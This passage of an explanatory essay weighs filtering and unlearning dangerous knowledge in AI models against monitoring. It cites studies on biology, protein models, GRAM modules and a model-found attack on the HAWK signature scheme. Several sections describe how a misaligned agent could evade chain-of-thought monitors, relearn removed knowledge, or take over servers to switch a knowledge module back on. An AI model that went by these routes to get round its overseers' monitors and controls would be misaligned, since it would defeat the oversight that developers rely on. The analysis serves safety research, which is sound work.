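Some of the decline may be hard to avoid. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. Wang and colleagues acknowledge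 that neither ability directly measures how often a monitor will miss something, but they conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

In the invented example, if monitoring stopped 80% of attempts instead of 90%, the risk from the model would double from 0.1% to 0.2%. Removal that halved the success of unstopped attempts would only bring it back to 0.1%. If monitoring stopped 50%, the total risk would be 0.6%, and even near-perfect safeguards against users would leave it at 0.5%. Removal would cut the 0.6% to 0.3%. The redundancy objection depends on alignment or monitoring being good enough, so it weakens as monitoring gets worse.

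But removal and monitoring might fail at the same time, and for the same reason, when a model can rediscover the removed knowledge. If a model can reason at length without writing anything down, it may be able to work out a missing hacking technique without a monitor seeing any sign of it. This possibility weakens Roger's case for removing such knowledge, which relied on people being able to read the model's reasoning.

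Removal will probably last longer for facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the results of particular experiments on viruses. An agent would have to search for or download those facts, which a monitor can detect even when the model's reasoning is uninformative. The developer can also block this by restricting what the agent may read. Removal seems most likely to add safety for an API model when the missing knowledge is hard to reconstruct and the developer controls the other ways of getting it.

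## What removal costs and what a model can relearn or work out

Anthropic looked into data filtering as a way to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and decided it wasn't the right approach. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at the company, gave the reasons on X. Wei grants that filtering is appealing because if a model never learned the material, neither a jailbreak nor a theft of the weights would bring it out. But removing only text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thinks more research could have improved those results, but that the filter would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic wasn't sure the gain in safety would be worth that loss.

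Wei also expects filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried filtering this kind of material too, but the filtering didn't provide enough assurance against misuse.

This sounds more pessimistic than Anthropic's published experiment, in which Chen and colleagues cut a model's advantage over guessing on weapons questions by about a third without significantly harming its performance in other subjects. Both accounts can be true, because a model that keeps two thirds of its advantage may still help a lot. Chen and colleagues also found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

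Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied that people would need more evidence before giving up on filtering. Wei hadn't explained whether Anthropic used a simple list of forbidden terms or a filter with several stages, or whether it tested the models with textbook questions or practical tasks. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's project, replacing them with extra general biology documents prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. Some of the harm to science that worried Anthropic might therefore come from how it filtered.

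O'Brien expects simple filters to struggle with narrow targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. This is a problem for developers, because broad filters also reduce a model's usefulness to scientists the most.

Wei adds that the balance could look quite different for misalignment, and there are two good reasons to think so. First, Anthropic preferred its Constitutional Classifiers partly because it can easily update them against new jailbreaks, an advantage that matters less when the threat is the model itself. Second, Wei was asking whether filtering could make a model truly unhelpful to a person who wants a weapon and may have months to work on it. A misaligned agent may have to finish before a monitor notices, so a filter that only slows it down could still be useful.

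How much removal slows the agent depends on how the agent regains the capability. It can read the missing material in a search result or a prompt, work it out from knowledge the developer let it keep, or use a permitted skill for a forbidden purpose.

### Looking it up

Removing a single fact may delay a model by no more than one web search. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information as soon as it appeared in the prompt. More capable models may need even less help. Rathi and Radford warn that a large model might pick up a dangerous capability from a few documents that slip through the filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. They mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents.

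They still think filtering would help in this case, because the model would have to reason at length about the forbidden subject, which would give a classifier much more text to check. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues make a similar argument about GRAM, the method that confines dual-use knowledge to removable modules, which they test in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). A reader asked them whether GRAM would still be useful once models could relearn what they had lost. They replied that the developer of a closed model can monitor what the model reads, and that a model that has to read millions of tokens of virology needs more computing power than one that already knows the subject.

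Both answers are more convincing when the removed knowledge is a whole field rather than a single fact. A model that knows no virology may not know what to search for, or which of two conflicting papers to trust. But both answers assume that someone checks what the model reads or writes, so removal without monitoring would delay the model very little.

An agent with some computing power could also retrain another model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn patterns in proteins as language models learn patterns in text. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses, but further training on the missing proteins restored nearly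 all of the lost performance. This cost no more than about $80 in computing time, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

Nobody outside the company could do this to a well-secured API model, and an agent can't normally retrain itself. But developers usually publish the weights of protein models, so an agent might download one and retrain that instead. It would need the right data and enough knowledge of biology to use the results. Removing virology from the agent could deprive it of that knowledge, but the agent's developer can't remove anything from a model that somebody else released.

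### Working it out

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer check, for instance, that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack put no real system at risk.

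HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it for an attack, but they hadn't established whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found in practice. Mythos found one, which reduced the expected work to recover a secret key for a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to break, but HAWK would have to double its key size to regain the security its designers intended.

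Filtering every known attack on HAWK out of the training data wouldn't have removed the new one, because no document described it. Removing the mathematics behind it would have been difficult. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by a cryptographer outside the company, explains that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and came from applying well-known tools more thoroughly, and people who design secure signature schemes need those same tools.

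The result is weaker evidence about a model that has to rely entirely on what it learned in training, because Mythos reviewed published papers extensively and so looked up part of what it used. A researcher also guided it occasionally, though mostly on how to organise the work.

It also took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. In a separate project on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, Claude at first wrote that no improvement was possible. After a researcher pushed it several times, it produced about a billion tokens of output before finding a faster attack. Removal can therefore slow down a model that has to work out an attack itself, sometimes by days.

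The delay will probably shrink. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. Progress may be slower in biology, because a new idea about a virus usually has to be tested in a laboratory, while Mythos could test its attack on a computer in a few hours.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty that a model may combine pieces of information that each seem harmless into something dangerous, and that unlearning those pieces could do a lot of damage to beneficial uses. It is still unclear how often this happens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved. The HAWK case suggests that they can in cryptography, at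 least for a very capable model with access to the literature.

After unlearning, a model may still reveal a fact when asked about it indirectly. Suppose a developer makes a model forget where a scientist was born. The model may fail a direct question about the birthplace but still answer correctly when asked which river runs through it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with indirect ones that require several steps. With five unlearning methods, most of the models revealed forgotten facts more often when asked indirectly. The facts were probably still in the weights, so the models weren't quite working them out from nothing. But an agent could recover a fact through the same indirect steps, so developers need to test for this too.

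### Using a permitted skill for harm

Removing information can't slow a model down if the developer keeps everything the model needs to do harm. Roger concedes this in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, and gives the example of a model that helps students with hacking exercises. If the developer wants to keep that ability, removing information won't stop the model from helping a criminal. The same applies when the model itself is the threat. An agent that a company uses to look for flaws in its own servers has the skill it would need to attack other servers.

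Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to be a partial example, since it could still solve most hacking tasks after the cuts. But it isn't a clean test of filtering. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most differences coming from later training. If that is right, the model may have learned a good deal about hacking before Moonshot began removing material. A model that had never seen the material might have done worse.

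Roger also concedes that removal can't prevent a model from rediscovering forbidden information or relearning it from a prompt, and that models will be able to do more of this as they improve. Developers would then need monitoring or some other way to stop harmful actions. Roger expects removal to help during a critical period when models are becoming both very useful and very dangerous, but not against "radically superintelligent AIs", which could presumably work out almost any knowledge they lacked.

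A related problem arises well before that point. In the GRAM experiments, Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module made a bigger difference in larger models when each was compared with a normal model of the same size. In absolute terms, however, the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to have lost. A developer that considers one model's knowledge of virology dangerous therefore can't assume that a much larger model with the virology removed will be safer.

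### What scientists and defenders lose

Results from the protein models suggest how imprecise filtering can be. One test compared the model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how much the 3-billion-weight model's scores fell when Maiwald and colleagues left out all viral proteins.

| Family of viruses | Drop in score | Number of tests |
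|---|---|---|
| Retroviruses, which include HIV | 0.34 | 6 |
| Flaviviruses, which include dengue | 0.29, but uncertain | 3 |
| Influenza viruses and their relatives | 0.02 | 9 |
| One family of viruses that infect bacteria | 0.01 | 5 |
| All viral tests | 0.12 | 31 |

The filter hardly affected predictions about influenza, which the researchers class as a pathogen of concern, and did most of its damage to predictions about retroviruses. One likely reason is that the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance there had the furthest to fall. The filter would have made the models less useful to scientists working on HIV, a retrovirus, while doing little about influenza. In a separate test of how well the models predicted protein sequences, most of the loss was again in viruses that infect humans but aren't on the list of concern. Predictions about non-viral proteins hardly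 changed.

In cybersecurity, removal would mainly hurt defenders. HAWK's weakness was found before anyone relied on the scheme because Anthropic had a model that could attack it. If the model had lacked that skill, HAWK might have become a standard despite being much less secure than its designers promised. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), Moonshot similarly argues that models with published weights let more organisations check their own software.

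If a developer removed a model's ability to exploit flaws but kept its ability to find them, security staff, who already struggle to keep up with the bugs that models find, would have a lot more checking to do. This is because a working attack is often the best proof that a flaw is real. Anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack needs far too much computation to run, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

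Some methods have specific drawbacks. If a developer taught a model fake vulnerabilities or other false facts, as Roger suggests, the model might pass them on to an honest user, and Roger acknowledges that this raises ethical concerns. A developer who filters training data has to get the filter right the first time, because it must be ready before a long and expensive training run, and experiments on small models only imperfectly predict what a large one will learn.

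### A fuller model for vetted users

Developers could avoid some of these drawbacks by removing a capability from most copies of a model and keeping it in a few. O'Brien proposes giving more than 99% of users a filtered model, which might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The company would train a second copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to people who registered in advance, such as biologists. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement, and their results indicate that a developer could add the removed material back fairly efficiently without training a new model from scratch, though doing so would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

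This would deal with much of the problem of human misuse, because most scientists who need the knowledge could get it and most other people couldn't. But the fuller model would pose as great a misalignment risk as if the company had filtered nothing.

Far fewer agents would have the knowledge, so the total risk from misalignment would probably fall, but by less than 99%. Biologists are more likely than other customers to connect an agent to laboratory equipment, which a misaligned model would otherwise find hard to get. But a company can watch a small number of agents closely, and could have a monitor check every order or robot command before it goes through. The company would also have to decide which version its own staff use, and the filtered one seems the better default.

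### Modules for particular tasks

With GRAM, a developer could decide which knowledge a model should have for each task. An agent that keeps a virology laboratory's accounts could run without the virology module, even though the laboratory has permission to use it. This follows the security principle of "least privilege", giving each user or program only the access its task requires. Roland and colleagues tried up to 20 modules in a small model trained on children's stories, and it still did nearly as well as a normal model on the topics they kept. A large company might therefore be able to divide knowledge finely.

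This protects against a misaligned model better than giving every agent at a vetted laboratory the fuller version. However, an agent working on viruses would still have the virology module, and would also be the most likely to have access to a suitable laboratory. In programming, the cybersecurity module might have to be on much of the time, because agents that write or review code need to recognise unsafe code.

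The switch could also be a weak point. The economical way to run GRAM is to serve everyone from one model and turn modules on or off for each customer, so the knowledge stays on the company's servers. A misaligned agent that gained control of those servers could turn a module back on and restore the capability in full, though it might lack the skill to break in if its own cybersecurity module was off. Deleting the module from a separate copy would be safer, but the company would then have to run more than one model.

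Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would last when a developer trains the model to follow instructions for use in a real product.

### Removing what few people need

A model loses the least usefulness when developers remove only material with little beneficial use. Wei wouldn't rule out filtering for subjects like this, and most of the facts about a model's own situation that Roger wants to remove would have little beneficial use. For example, a typical customer would hardly notice if a model didn't know how its developer monitors agents. Wei, Roger, and Rathi and Radford are also open to filtering out some texts about how AI systems might misbehave and how people try to catch them.

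This kind of removal seems better suited to misalignment than to misuse. A criminal who wants a virus or an exploit gains little from knowing how an AI company monitors its models, but a misaligned agent trying to get around a monitor could gain a lot. Those details would also be hard for the agent to work out, and the company can control who reads them if it keeps them off the public internet.

Roger makes exceptions for models that study misalignment or work on defences, which would still need the knowledge because they could hardly improve a monitor without knowing how monitors fail. These models would remain a misalignment risk, perhaps a larger one than a model that assists biologists, because they would work inside the company with access to its code and computing power. A developer could reduce this risk by having them study copies of its monitors, while other systems that they can't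 change monitor their actions.
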